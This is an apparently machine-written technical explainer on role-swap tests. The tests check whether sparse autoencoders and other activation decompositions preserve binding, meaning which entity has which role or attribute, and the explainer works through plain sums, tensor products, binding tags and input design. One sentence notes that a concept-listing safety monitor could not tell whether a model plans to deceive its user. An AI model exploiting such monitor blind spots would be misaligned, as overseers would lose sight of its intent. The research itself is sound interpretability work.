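# Role-swap tests of whether an activation decomposition captures binding

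## What binding is and what a role-swap test asks

"A red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" contain the same words but describe different scenes. Both scenes contain red, blue, a square and a circle, so a list of their contents doesn't distinguish them. Binding is the information about which entity goes with which attribute or role, beyond which entities and attributes are present. Similarly, "the doctor helped the lawyer" and "the lawyer helped the doctor" share every word but differ in who helped whom. A role is a slot in a structure, such as subject or object, and a filler is what occupies it, such as "doctor" or "lawyer".

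A role-swap test uses pairs like these to check a common way of interpreting neural networks, which is to split a network's internal states into simpler parts and label each part. A researcher swaps the roles of two entities, or the attributes assigned to them, keeps everything else the same, and looks at whether the parts change as they should. If the parts for both doctor sentences are "doctor", "lawyer" and "helping", the method has lost the difference between the sentences, even though every label is correct.

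Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) define binding formally in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. Their feature code for a scene is a row of ones and zeros that marks whether each feature occurs anywhere in the scene. Their object code does the same for each possible object, where an object is a particular combination of features. The object code determines the feature code, since a scene with a red square contains something red, but the feature code doesn't always determine the object code. Two colours and two shapes allow four possible objects, and seven different sets of those objects contain all four features: the two scenes above, four scenes with three objects each, and the scene with all four. If every scene has exactly two objects, this feature code still leaves two candidates, and choosing between them takes one bit of information when both are equally common. Huang and colleagues measure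 binding, given the features, as the amount of this remaining uncertainty about the objects that a network's internal representation removes.

### Activations and probes

Most of the work on binding in language models concerns transformers, the design behind current chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token's place in the sequence is its token position. At every layer the network holds a list of numbers for each position, often thousands of numbers long. That list is an activation vector. The residual stream is the running total that passes from layer to layer at a given position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, leaving out a rescaling step, as

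$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector for the token and each layer $k$ adds two contributions. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the MLP part (a small feed-forward network) transforms each position on its own.

Because attention moves information between positions, the vector at one position can hold a lot of information about the words before it. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" by reading the vector at the full stop, since earlier work had found that this position captures the content of the whole sentence. Anyone looking for binding therefore has to choose a site (a layer and a token position) and may choose the wrong one.

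The most common tool for reading a site is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activation vector. It computes $Wh + b$, which gives one score per possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest score. A probe for "is anything red?" should give the same answer for both coloured scenes, but a probe for "what colour is the square?" can get both right only if the vector carries binding. Barez and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, and that a poor score does not show that the information is missing.

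### The feature-list picture

Much interpretability work assumes that an activation is a sum of the concepts present. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and in its strong form it reads

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction in activation space that stands for one concept, and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept applies to the current input. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" has their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

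Addition ignores order, so the vectors for the words in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. Zhang and McCoy point out that a network that has to reverse 2, 1, 7 cannot work from a "bag-of-numbers", because 2, 7, 1 contains the same numbers. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) proves a version of this for models that match images to captions by comparing one vector for each. Lo defines a swap as exchanging the attributes of two objects, so that "a red car and a blue dog" becomes "a blue car and a red dog". If the caption's vector depends only on which words occur and how often, the caption and its swap receive the same vector, and no image encoder can score the right caption above the wrong one. Real text encoders receive the words in order, so the theorem describes a limiting case rather than any deployed system.

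The obvious repair is to add pairings to the list. With one direction for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object", the two chasing sentences get different sums. McCoy and colleagues and Zhang and McCoy both doubt that language models work this way, because the list would have to be enormous. Twenty colours and fifty shapes need 70 entries as separate concepts and 1,000 as pairings, and a language has far more words and slots than that. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because many researchers suspect that networks already pack far more directions into a vector than it has dimensions, and a network might have dedicated directions only for common pairings. A stronger reason for doubt is that networks seem to combine fillers and roles systematically, which McCoy and colleagues tested on combinations they had held out when fitting their account of the network. Whether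 a given network lists pairings, and which ones, has to be tested case by case.

### Decompositions and sparse autoencoders

A decomposition rewrites an activation vector as a combination of simpler parts that are meant to be interpretable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats decomposition as the first of three steps in reverse-engineering a network, followed by describing what each part does and validating those descriptions. A role-swap test belongs to the validation step. If it fails, the decomposition may have produced the wrong parts, or the parts may be fine and their descriptions wrong.

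The decomposition that has drawn the most attention is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

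The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ numbers, multiplies it by a matrix, adds an offset, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The result $f(x)$ has $m$ numbers, one value per latent, and $m$ is usually several times larger than $n$. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$ by multiplying each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by its latent's value and adding the results. These columns are the dictionary, with one direction per latent.

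Training minimises a loss that, in its standard form, has two terms:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the latent values, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Designers usually fix the length of the dictionary directions. Otherwise training could shrink all the latent values and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the latent values sparser. Designers hope that a few active latents, each with a clear meaning, will account for each activation.

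This loss does not reward the SAE for keeping track of roles. If binding accounts for little of the variation in the activations, an SAE can drop it and still reconstruct them well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, argues more generally that recovering a particular structure is a separate goal from reconstruction and sparsity, and needs its own evidence.

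The decoder's output is also a weighted sum of fixed directions, so it has the same difficulty as a feature list. Some latents are marginal, meaning they activate when something is present, whatever it is bound to, as a "doctor" latent would. Others are conjunctive and activate for one pairing, such as "doctor as subject". If an SAE has only marginal latents, and each takes the same value before and after a swap, it must produce the same reconstruction for both inputs. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with the word "Starbucks". A standard SAE can represent the company with its own latent, which hides any link to "star" and "coffee", or with the "star" and "coffee" latents together, which looks no different from a text that happens to mention both. The paper proposes a decoder that also multiplies latents together. "Starbucks" is a case of fused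 meaning rather than swapped roles, but both problems arise because a plain sum has no term for how its members relate.

### Earlier work on binding

In the visual cortex, different groups of neurons respond to colour, shape and motion, which leaves open how the brain joins the right colour to the right shape when several objects are in view. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed in 1980 that people register simple features in parallel and need attention to combine them into objects, and Christoph von der Malsburg published another influential treatment in 1981. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a similar concern about artificial networks, arguing that they were inherently limited in expressing directed relations, in which it matters who does what to whom. Paul Smolensky answered in 1990 with tensor product representations,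 a code that multiplies the vector for each filler with the vector for its role and sums the products. He was proposing a way to design a network to hold structure. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, have since asked whether ordinary networks develop such a code without being designed to.

The question of binding came up again in interpretability once SAEs and related methods began to find large numbers of readable features. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) argued that this success is incomplete without an account of how networks combine features to represent relations. For example, adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same sum whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara is perched on the duck. They also described two ways in which a network that does encode relations could cause a search for features to fail.

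Suppose a layer adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector. A concept such as toxicity then has one direction when the current word is toxic and another when the previous word is. An SAE would probably find both and list them as separate features, so $m$ concepts would fill $2m$ dictionary entries. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates "echo" features. They can also make it harder to steer the network. A probe trained on the last word of a prompt may learn only the previous-word direction if that last word is harmless. Subtracting that direction might do little to make the output less toxic if the next word depends mostly on the current-word direction.

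The opposite danger is that relational information goes undetected. Wattenberg and Viégas call such information "dark matter". If a network gives every pair of concepts its own direction, a thousand concepts can yield a million pairs, and many will be too rare in the data for an SAE to learn. In their example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to find while "inspiring architecture" is not. Binding IDs are a harder case. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds a tag to an entity and a matching tag to its attribute so that it can pair them later. The tags have no meaning beyond the match. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that the tags could be effectively random from one text to the next, as long as different entities get different ones, which would leave no stable pattern for an SAE to learn.

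They present all this as conjecture, worked out in idealised settings with independent features and random matrices. It is useful here mainly because each danger would produce a recognisable result in a role-swap test. With echo features, the swap should switch off one "doctor" latent and switch on another, so a researcher who compares only the labels will see "doctor" both times and may conclude that nothing happened. With dark matter, the activation changes but the latents hardly change.

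### The two questions

A role-swap test checks whether the latents change as the swap requires and whether the effects the decomposition predicts match what the model does.

For the doctor and the lawyer, the latents meet the requirement if something in them marks the doctor as helper in one sentence and as helped in the other, while latents for presence stay roughly the same. To test effects, we ask the model who helped and measure the logit difference, which is its raw score for "doctor" minus its raw score for "lawyer". If the model understands the sentences, the swap should turn this difference from positive to negative. We get the decomposition's predicted shift by changing only the latents, by as much as the swap changes them, and measuring the change in the logit difference. If all the latents are marginal and don't change, the predicted shift is zero, even though the model's actual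 logit difference changes.

The answers can differ. Latents may track the roles perfectly while the model uses binding information from a part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Or the predicted effect may be right even though no single latent has a clear description, because the binding is spread over hundreds of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction for SAE features in general. A feature might predict sentiment, be useful for steering sentiment, or take part in the model's own computation of sentiment, and each of these claims needs a different test.

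No single paper defines the role-swap test under this name. Its steps come from studies of tensor products, SAEs, vision models and entity binding in language models, and few of those studies cover more than two or three steps. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* comes fairly close on the language side. It trains a two-layer transformer on facts such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." and works out how the model retrieves the right fact, which provides a known binding code for judging an SAE.

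In a role-swap test, the researcher first writes down what each hypothesis about the encoding predicts for a swap, then builds pairs of inputs that differ only in who has which role. The next step is to check that the activations at the chosen site carry this difference, since no decomposition can recover what is not there. The researcher then compares the latents across each pair and does an interchange intervention, which exchanges the components suspected of carrying binding by running the model on one sentence with a component taken from the other. Finally, the researcher compares the effect that the decomposition predicts with the effect of the real swap. Every step includes controls, because exchanging two words also changes their positions in the sentence, and a latent that responds to position can look as if it responds to role.

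## What each way of encoding binding predicts under a swap

A swap test is informative only if the researcher knows beforehand what the swap should do, which depends on how the network encodes binding. Suppose a scene has an object $o_1$ with attribute $a_1$ and an object $o_2$ with attribute $a_2$, and the swap exchanges the attributes. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the activation vectors on the original and swapped inputs, and let $D = h - h'$ be the swap difference. Each candidate code gives a formula for $h$, and $D$ follows by subtraction.

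### Plain sums

The simplest code adds one vector for each thing present:

$$h = e(o_1) + e(a_1) + e(o_2) + e(a_2)$$

The swapped scene has the same four terms in a different order, so $h' = h$ and $D = 0$.

The result holds beyond addition, for any encoder that Lo calls pairing-blind, meaning its output depends only on which symbols occur and how often. Lo measures binding by an image's score with its own caption minus its score with the swapped one. For a pairing-blind caption encoder this margin is zero, and accuracy falls to chance. The same argument applies to a language model that answers from a single pairing-blind vector. Its later layers receive the same input for both scenes, so it gives the same answer to "what colour is the square?" and can be right on only one of them.

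Lo adds that if only the image encoder is pairing-blind, the margins for a scene and its swap sum to zero. The model can then get one of the two right, perhaps because of a general preference for red squares, but never both. A researcher who tests only one member of each pair could mistake that preference for binding.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which losing binding information would be serious. A safety monitor that only lists active concepts cannot distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model, because both situations involve the same concepts.

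### A colour-and-shape example by hand

Suppose now that the activation does carry binding, and the question is whether a decomposition keeps it. Give each possible object its own coordinate, in the order red-square, red-circle, blue-square, blue-circle. A red square with a blue circle is $(1,0,0,1)$. The swap, a red circle with a blue square, is $(0,1,1,0)$. The difference is

$$D = (1,-1,-1,1)$$

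A marginal latent for "red" must weight both red objects equally, so its direction is $(1,1,0,0)$. Likewise, "blue" is $(0,0,1,1)$, "square" is $(1,0,1,0)$ and "circle" is $(0,1,0,1)$. The dot product of each direction with $D$ is zero. For "square", it is $1 + 0 - 1 + 0 = 0$. Every weighted sum of the four directions is therefore also orthogonal to $D$.

The best reconstruction from these directions is therefore what remains of each activation after removing the part that lies along $D$:

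$$(1,0,0,1) - \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1) = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$$

$$(0,1,1,0) + \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1) = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$$

The marginal dictionary rebuilds both scenes as half of every possible object, which it can do by giving all four latents the value ¼. Each latent's label is correct, but the decomposition has lost the binding, which was the only difference between the scenes.

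In this example the loss is easy to notice, because each reconstruction misses half of the activation's squared length. Real activations vary mostly because texts and images have different contents, and binding may account for little of that variation. Suppose content accounts for 96% of the variance and binding for 4%, along directions orthogonal to the content. A dictionary that reconstructs the content perfectly and ignores binding then has an explained variance of

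$$1 - \frac{0.04}{1} = 0.96$$

An SAE that explains 96% of the variance would normally be considered good. Yet within a swap pair, where the content is constant, it explains none of the variance. The missing 4% can still determine the answer. If the total variance is 1, binding could be a coordinate that equals +0.2 for one pairing and −0.2 for the other, since $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If a later layer multiplies this coordinate by 50, the logit difference changes by 20 between the two pairings.

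*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) approximated two-object scene vectors from CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, as sums of simpler vectors. In the text encoder, a sum of vectors for single concepts, such as colours, explained 83–84% of the variance, even though it leaves out which concepts are paired. A sum of vectors for whole objects explained 90–92%. The paper then subtracted the concept vectors and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.06 for concepts, but only from 1.00 to 0.99 for objects.

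Dawlah and colleagues also cite a subspace of the residual stream, identified by Gurnee and colleagues, that holds only 6–7% of the activation variance. Replacing one concept with another inside it still has a decisive effect on the model's output. This replacement changes which concepts are present rather than their roles, so it shows only that variance is a poor guide to importance.

### One direction per pairing

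The coordinates in the example belong to a code that gives each pairing its own direction. Write $p(o,a)$ for the vector that stands for object $o$ with attribute $a$. The activation is the sum of the pair vectors, and Lo writes the swap difference as

$$D = p(o_1,a_1) + p(o_2,a_2) - p(o_1,a_2) - p(o_2,a_1)$$

This formula also shows what a swap measures. Any pair vector can be split into an average, a part that depends only on the object, a part that depends only on the attribute, and a remainder:

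$$p(o,a) = m + u(o) + v(a) + i(o,a)$$

Substituting this into $D$ cancels $m$, both $u$ terms and both $v$ terms, because each occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign for every object and attribute. Only the $i$ terms survive, so for codes that add up pair vectors, a swap isolates the interaction, the part of an activation that depends on a combination and is left after each factor's separate contribution is removed. If the interaction is zero, the pair code is a plain sum and the swap has no effect.

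The effect of a swap shrinks as the vector encodes more content. Lo studied a code that forms each pair vector by multiplying random object and attribute vectors of ±1s coordinate by coordinate, then adds the pair vectors and rescales the sum to length one. With $k$ objects in the scene, one minus the cosine similarity between a scene and its swap is close to $2/k$. Simulations with 4,096 dimensions gave 0.9995, 0.4999 and 0.2493 for two, four and eight objects. Nesting shrinks the effect faster. If each phrase combines $b$ parts in this way and the swap is $d$ levels down, the value is $2b^{-d}$, which is 0.25 for two-way branching and three levels. A code that binds correctly can therefore respond only weakly to a swap deep inside a long sentence.

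### Tensor products

A tensor product representation (TPR) builds its pair vectors out of separate filler and role vectors. The tensor product $f \otimes r$ is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of $f$ times the $j$-th number of $r$. The code adds up the tables for all the pairs. In the version that Zhang and McCoy and McCoy and colleagues fit to neural networks, a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ then turn the total into an activation:

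$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}$ lays the table out as one long list of numbers. The matrix is needed because, as Wattenberg and Viégas point out, the product of two vectors with $n$ numbers each has $n^2$ entries, too many for an activation with $n$. A network could only keep a compressed version.

Now exchange the two fillers. The offset cancels, and so does any pair that the swap leaves alone, such as the verb:

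$$D = W\,\mathrm{vec}\big(f_1 \otimes r_1 + f_2 \otimes r_2 - f_2 \otimes r_1 - f_1 \otimes r_2\big)$$

$$D = W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_1 - f_2) \otimes (r_1 - r_2)\big)$$

This is purely an interaction term, a difference between fillers multiplied by a difference between roles. It is zero only if the fillers are the same, the roles are the same, or $W$ maps this product to zero. Because the verb doesn't occur in $D$, the formula also predicts that the difference between "the doctor helped the lawyer" and its swap is the same vector as the difference between "the doctor called the lawyer" and its swap.

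The colour-and-shape example is also a TPR, with the shapes as roles. Let red be $(1,0)$, blue $(0,1)$, square $(1,0)$ and circle $(0,1)$. The table for a red square and a blue circle, read row by row, is $(1,0,0,1)$, and $(f_1 - f_2)\otimes(r_1 - r_2) = (1,-1)\otimes(1,-1) = (1,-1,-1,1)$.

To get a filler back out, one multiplies the table by an unbinding vector $u_j$ chosen so that $r_j \cdot u_j = 1$ and $r_i \cdot u_j = 0$ for every other role. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, and the roles may overlap. Let doctor be $(1,0)$, lawyer $(0,1)$, subject $(1,0)$ and object $(1,1)$. For "the doctor helped the lawyer", leaving out the verb, the table is

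$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The unbinding vector for the subject is $(1,-1)$, and multiplying the table by it gives $(1,0)$, the doctor. The swapped sentence's table has rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and multiplying it by the same vector gives $(0,1)$, the lawyer.

Sources seem to disagree about how to read a TPR because their claims concern different questions. Zhang and McCoy show that a linear probe for "who is the subject?" can be an unbinding operation, because every step of unbinding is linear. Dawlah and colleagues argue that reading a role back from a TPR takes a decision function that multiplies activation dimensions together, so they add a quadratic probe. When the role is fixed and the filler is unknown, the unbinding vector is a constant and a linear probe is enough. When a single probe has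 to decide whether any given entity is agent or patient, the unknown filler multiplies the role. For example, if the filler and the role are each +1 or −1, a product of +1 could mean that both are +1 or that both are −1, so no threshold on the product recovers the role. Multiplying the product by the filler does recover it. If real fillers share a common component, as words for people probably do, a linear probe can partly succeed. Because a linear probe for role can fail even on a TPR, its failure is weaker evidence against a TPR than the failure of a linear probe for "who is the subject?".

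Several other codes turn out to be close relatives. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a code for ordered pairs, additive matrix binding, that transforms each member with its own matrix:

$$h = Ax + By$$

Its swap difference is $(A - B)(x - y)$. Despite the name, it is no plain sum, since the matrices mark the roles. It equals a TPR with roles $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in which $W$ consists of $A$ and $B$ side by side. Uselis and colleagues compared formulas that multiply concept vectors coordinate by coordinate, which amounts to keeping only the diagonal of the tensor product table. For scenes with two ordered objects, one of their formulas adds up the concept vectors and then adds the product of all four:

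$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} u_{k,c_{ik}} + \prod_{i=1}^{2}\prod_{k=1}^{2} v_{i,k,c_{ik}}$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is the value of concept type $k$ (colour or shape) for object $i$. The sum contributes nothing to $D$. The product contributes only because each $v$ also depends on which object it describes. Without the index $i$, the formula would multiply the same four vectors for both scenes, and because multiplication, like addition, ignores order, the result would not depend on which colour goes with which shape. In transformers that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch, the sum alone predicted which concepts were present but not which objects were present, and adding products fixed this.

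The evidence for the TPR formula comes mostly from substitutions. Zhang and McCoy's version predicts that replacing one subject with another shifts the activation by the same vector regardless of the rest of the sentence. In ModernBERT, a text-embedding model, these shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the shift that the fitted TPR predicted. A role swap amounts to two substitutions at once, one in each slot, so the swap formula is a natural extension. However, these measurements did not test it.

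### Binding spread across tokens

A transformer has a vector at every token, so it can keep pairs separate by storing them at different tokens instead of encoding the whole scene in one vector.

Additive tags are one way to do this. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* proposes that the activations at the $k$-th entity and the $k$-th attribute are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

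The $f$ vectors carry content and the $b$ vectors are the tags, or binding IDs. In "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.", Alice and Paris receive tags with $k=0$, and Bob and London receive tags with $k=1$.

What a swap of the cities changes depends on what one holds fixed. At the position of the first city, the content changes from Paris to London and the tag stays the same. If one follows the word "Paris" to its new position instead, the content stays and the tag changes by

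$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

which should be the same vector for every city. Neither comparison produces an interaction, since each token's vector is a plain sum. The multiplication happens later, when the model matches one tag against another. If a researcher adds the vectors of the two cities, the total is $f_A(\text{Paris}) + f_A(\text{London}) + b_A(0) + b_A(1)$ before and after the swap, so averaging over tokens destroys the binding even though every token has it.

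If a model binds with tags, swapping the tags of the two cities without changing their content should make it answer that Alice lives in London. Swapping the tags of the two people should do the same, and swapping both pairs should restore the original answer. Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern in a LLaMA language model.

Models can also retrieve an entity by its place in the order, such as "the second entity". *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) describes this as a positional mechanism, one of three that Gur-Arieh and colleagues identified in 2025. A plain swap of attributes cannot distinguish this mechanism from arbitrary tags, because the swap leaves the order of the slots unchanged.

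Co-location is a more direct solution, in which each token holds its own pair. The layer that gives rise to echo features works this way, because it mixes each token with the one before. In "a red square and a blue circle", the vector at "square" becomes

$$h_{\text{square}} = e(\text{square}) + A\,e(\text{red})$$

and the vector at "circle" holds blue in the same way. After the swap, the vector at "square" has changed by $A(e(\text{blue}) - e(\text{red}))$ and the vector at "circle" by the opposite amount. The changes cancel if one adds the two vectors, just as with tags.

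Replacing one entity distinguishes co-location from tags. If "Alice" becomes "Carol" and nothing else changes, the vector at "Paris" stays the same under a tag code, because the tag does not depend on who the entity is. Under co-location, that vector also represents Alice, so it changes.

A dictionary of marginal latents can be adequate for both codes. A "square" latent and a "previous word is red" latent, active on the same token, encode the pairing without any latent for red squares. The researcher must then record which latents are active together at each position, because a list pooled over the whole text is the same before and after the swap. The small transformer in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, for example, writes an address at each fact, made of the entity and the relation, and a separate payload that holds the answer. A sum of an entity part and a relation part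 explains 99.8% of the variance in the address. SAEs trained at that site did not produce one clean latent for each address, but separate entity and relation latents would describe an almost perfectly additive address better anyway. It is therefore fairer to test whether such an SAE recovers those parts.

### Order carried by magnitude

A network can also mark order by how strongly it writes each vector:

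$$h = \alpha x + \beta y, \qquad \alpha > \beta$$

The swap exchanges the weights, so the activations differ by $(\alpha - \beta)(x - y)$. With $x = (1,0)$, $y = (0,1)$ and weights 0.8 and 0.2, the activation goes from $(0.8, 0.2)$ to $(0.2, 0.8)$. It is still a weighted sum of two fixed directions, but the pairing-blind theorem does not apply because the weights depend on the order. *Order by Scale* found such a code in a small attention-only transformer, where researchers had expected something like $Ax + By$ on theoretical grounds.

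If binding is encoded in latent values, a role swap changes those values but not which latents are active, so a list of active latents would miss it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes SAEs whose latent values track order in this way. On its own, a "Bob" latent at 0.2 could mean that Bob comes second or that Bob is only faintly relevant, so the researcher has to compare latents with each other.

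### Does a list of pairings capture binding?

Conjunctive latents pass the swap. In the colour-and-shape example, a dictionary with one latent per object uses red-square and blue-circle for the first scene and red-circle and blue-square for the second, and it reconstructs both exactly. Zhang and McCoy treat such pairings, for example "actor as subject", as the ground truth when they score SAEs on simple sentences. They also build an SAE with these pairings as latents from a fitted TPR. The latent for "actor as subject" undoes $W$, unbinds the subject role and measures how well the result matches "actor". Across six models, these constructed SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average. In ModernBERT, an ordinary SAE explained more of the variance than the constructed one (98% against 93%), but its latents distinguished sentences with a given pairing from sentences without it only 73% of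 the time, compared with nearly 100% for the constructed SAE. So a TPR and a list of pairings can both be correct descriptions of the same activations.

The list can lose an object that has no latent of its own. Suppose the training data never contained a blue square, so the dictionary has latents for the other three objects only. It reconstructs the original scene perfectly but turns the swapped scene, $(0,1,1,0)$, into $(0,1,0,0)$. This removes the blue square entirely, including the information that something is blue and something is square, which a marginal dictionary would have kept. The list can also require many latents. Even Zhang and McCoy's sentences, with 77 occupations, five verbs and one template, need $77 + 77 + 5 = 159$. They also object that such a list doesn't represent how its entries relate, so "actor as subject" is no more closely related to "actor as object" than to "chef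 as object".

Adding marginal latents doesn't make the list much shorter. For 20 colours and 50 shapes, the marginals account for only 69 of the 1,000 independent dimensions (one for the average, 19 for colour and 49 for shape), which leaves 931 for the interaction. A TPR is compact only because it restricts the interaction. If five numbers are enough to describe a colour and five to describe a shape, the table has 25 entries and can represent every pairing, seen or unseen.

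That restriction separates the two accounts, but a good fit doesn't show that it holds. If the filler vectors are linearly independent, and the role vectors are too, then $W$ can map each pairing to any vector, so the TPR formula can reproduce an arbitrary list. Zhang and McCoy's fits for their patching experiments gave 128 dimensions to 82 words and four dimensions to three roles, so both sets of vectors could be linearly independent. Evidence for a TPR rather than a list has to come from pairings held out of the fit, which McCoy and colleagues tested with some success.

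Wattenberg and Viégas suggest checking the dictionary itself for one linear transformation that pairs up many apparently redundant features. If a single matrix maps the direction for "doctor as subject" to "doctor as object", "lawyer as subject" to "lawyer as object", and so on for words left out when estimating the matrix, then the dictionary has the structure of a role code and can be extended to new words. If every word needs its own matrix, the dictionary covers only the pairings it lists. A conjunctive dictionary captures binding for the pairings it contains, and a researcher can fairly report that along with how many pairings it covers. To claim that it captures how the network binds, the researcher would also need to show that its latents factor into fillers and roles.

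### The predictions side by side

The table assumes that the network relies on the given code and that the question it is asked has opposite answers for the original and swapped inputs.

| Code | Swap difference in the activation | Change expected in the latents | Change expected in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Zero | None | None; the model gives the same answer twice and can be right only once |
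| One direction per pairing | Two pair directions replace two others | Two conjunctive latents switch off and two switch on; marginal latents keep their values | The answer reverses for pairings on the list; the code makes no prediction for others |
| TPR | $W\,\mathrm{vec}((f_1-f_2)\otimes(r_1-r_2))$ | Conjunctive latents change, or a group of latents that together express the interaction; marginal latents keep their values | The answer reverses, also for new pairings of familiar fillers and roles |
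| Additive tags | At a fixed position the content changes and the tag stays; for a given word the tag changes | The same content and tag latents occur in the text, in new combinations at each token | The answer reverses; exchanging only the attributes' tags reverses it too, and exchanging the entities' tags as well restores it |
| Co-location | Each token's vector exchanges one partner for the other | Latents for the partner move from one token to the other | The answer reverses; replacing the vector at one token changes the answer about that pair only |
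| Relative magnitude | $(\alpha-\beta)(x-y)$ | The same latents stay active and exchange values | The answer reverses; setting the two values equal removes the model's preference |

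## Building the swapped inputs

The predicted swap differences hold only if both inputs contain the same things and differ only in the pairing. An exchange meets this condition, such as changing "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." to "Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France." A replacement does not, because it introduces something new, as when "Alice lives in France" becomes "Alice lives in Japan". A dictionary of marginal latents can handle any replacement, because its "France" latent switches off and its "Japan" latent switches on. Success on replacements is therefore no evidence of binding, but several published "swap" scores measure replacements.

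In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with one dedicated latent per relation. By adding the university latent's direction, they made a model answer a birth-date question with the person's university. These "swaps" worked 84.7% of the time at the best layer, but they change which relation the model looks up, not who has which attribute. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) suppressed the latents for one US state and amplified those for another. This made the model answer with the other state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. It isn't a role swap either, because it replaces one entity with another.

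Counting how often each word appears in the two texts is enough to tell a swap from a replacement. If one text contains a word that the other lacks, the pair is a replacement, and a model that ignores order could distinguish the texts. Replacements are still useful for comparison. In the idealised code that Lo studied, replacing one object-attribute pair lowers the cosine similarity about half as much as a swap, which changes two pairs. An activation that changes a lot under replacements but hardly at all under swaps probably carries content without binding.

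### Four texts for two pairs

One exchange is not enough, because moving words also changes their order. With two people and two countries, a researcher can exchange the names, the countries, or both:

| Text | Change | First name | First country | Who lives in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand. | None | Alice | France | Alice |
| 2. Bob lives in France. Alice lives in Thailand. | Names exchanged | Bob | France | Bob |
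| 3. Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France. | Countries exchanged | Alice | Thailand | Bob |
| 4. Bob lives in Thailand. Alice lives in France. | Both exchanged | Bob | Thailand | Alice |

Texts 2 and 3 state the same new facts in different orders. Text 4 states the original facts in reverse order. Any two of the four texts differ in exactly two of the last three columns, so no single pair isolates binding. A latent that changes between texts 1 and 2 may be responding to who lives in France or to which name came first.

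The full set separates them. Let $n$ be +1 if Alice comes first and −1 if Bob does, and let $c$ be +1 if France comes first and −1 if Thailand does. The product $nc$ is then +1 when Alice lives in France and −1 when Bob does. At any site, we can write the activation as

$$h = m + n\,u + c\,v + nc\,w$$

This assumes nothing about the network, since four vectors can always fit four activations. Here $m$ is the average, $u$ the effect of name order, $v$ the effect of country order, and $w$ the effect of binding. Subtracting the activations for the numbered texts gives

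$$h_1 - h_2 = 2u + 2w, \qquad h_1 - h_3 = 2v + 2w, \qquad h_1 - h_4 = 2u + 2v$$

$$h_1 - h_2 - h_3 + h_4 = 4w$$

Only the last combination isolates binding. The same sum applies to a single latent. A latent for "Alice comes first" has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 on the four texts, so its sum is $1 - 0 - 1 + 0 = 0$. A latent for "Alice lives in France" has the values 1, 0, 0, 1, so its sum is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$.

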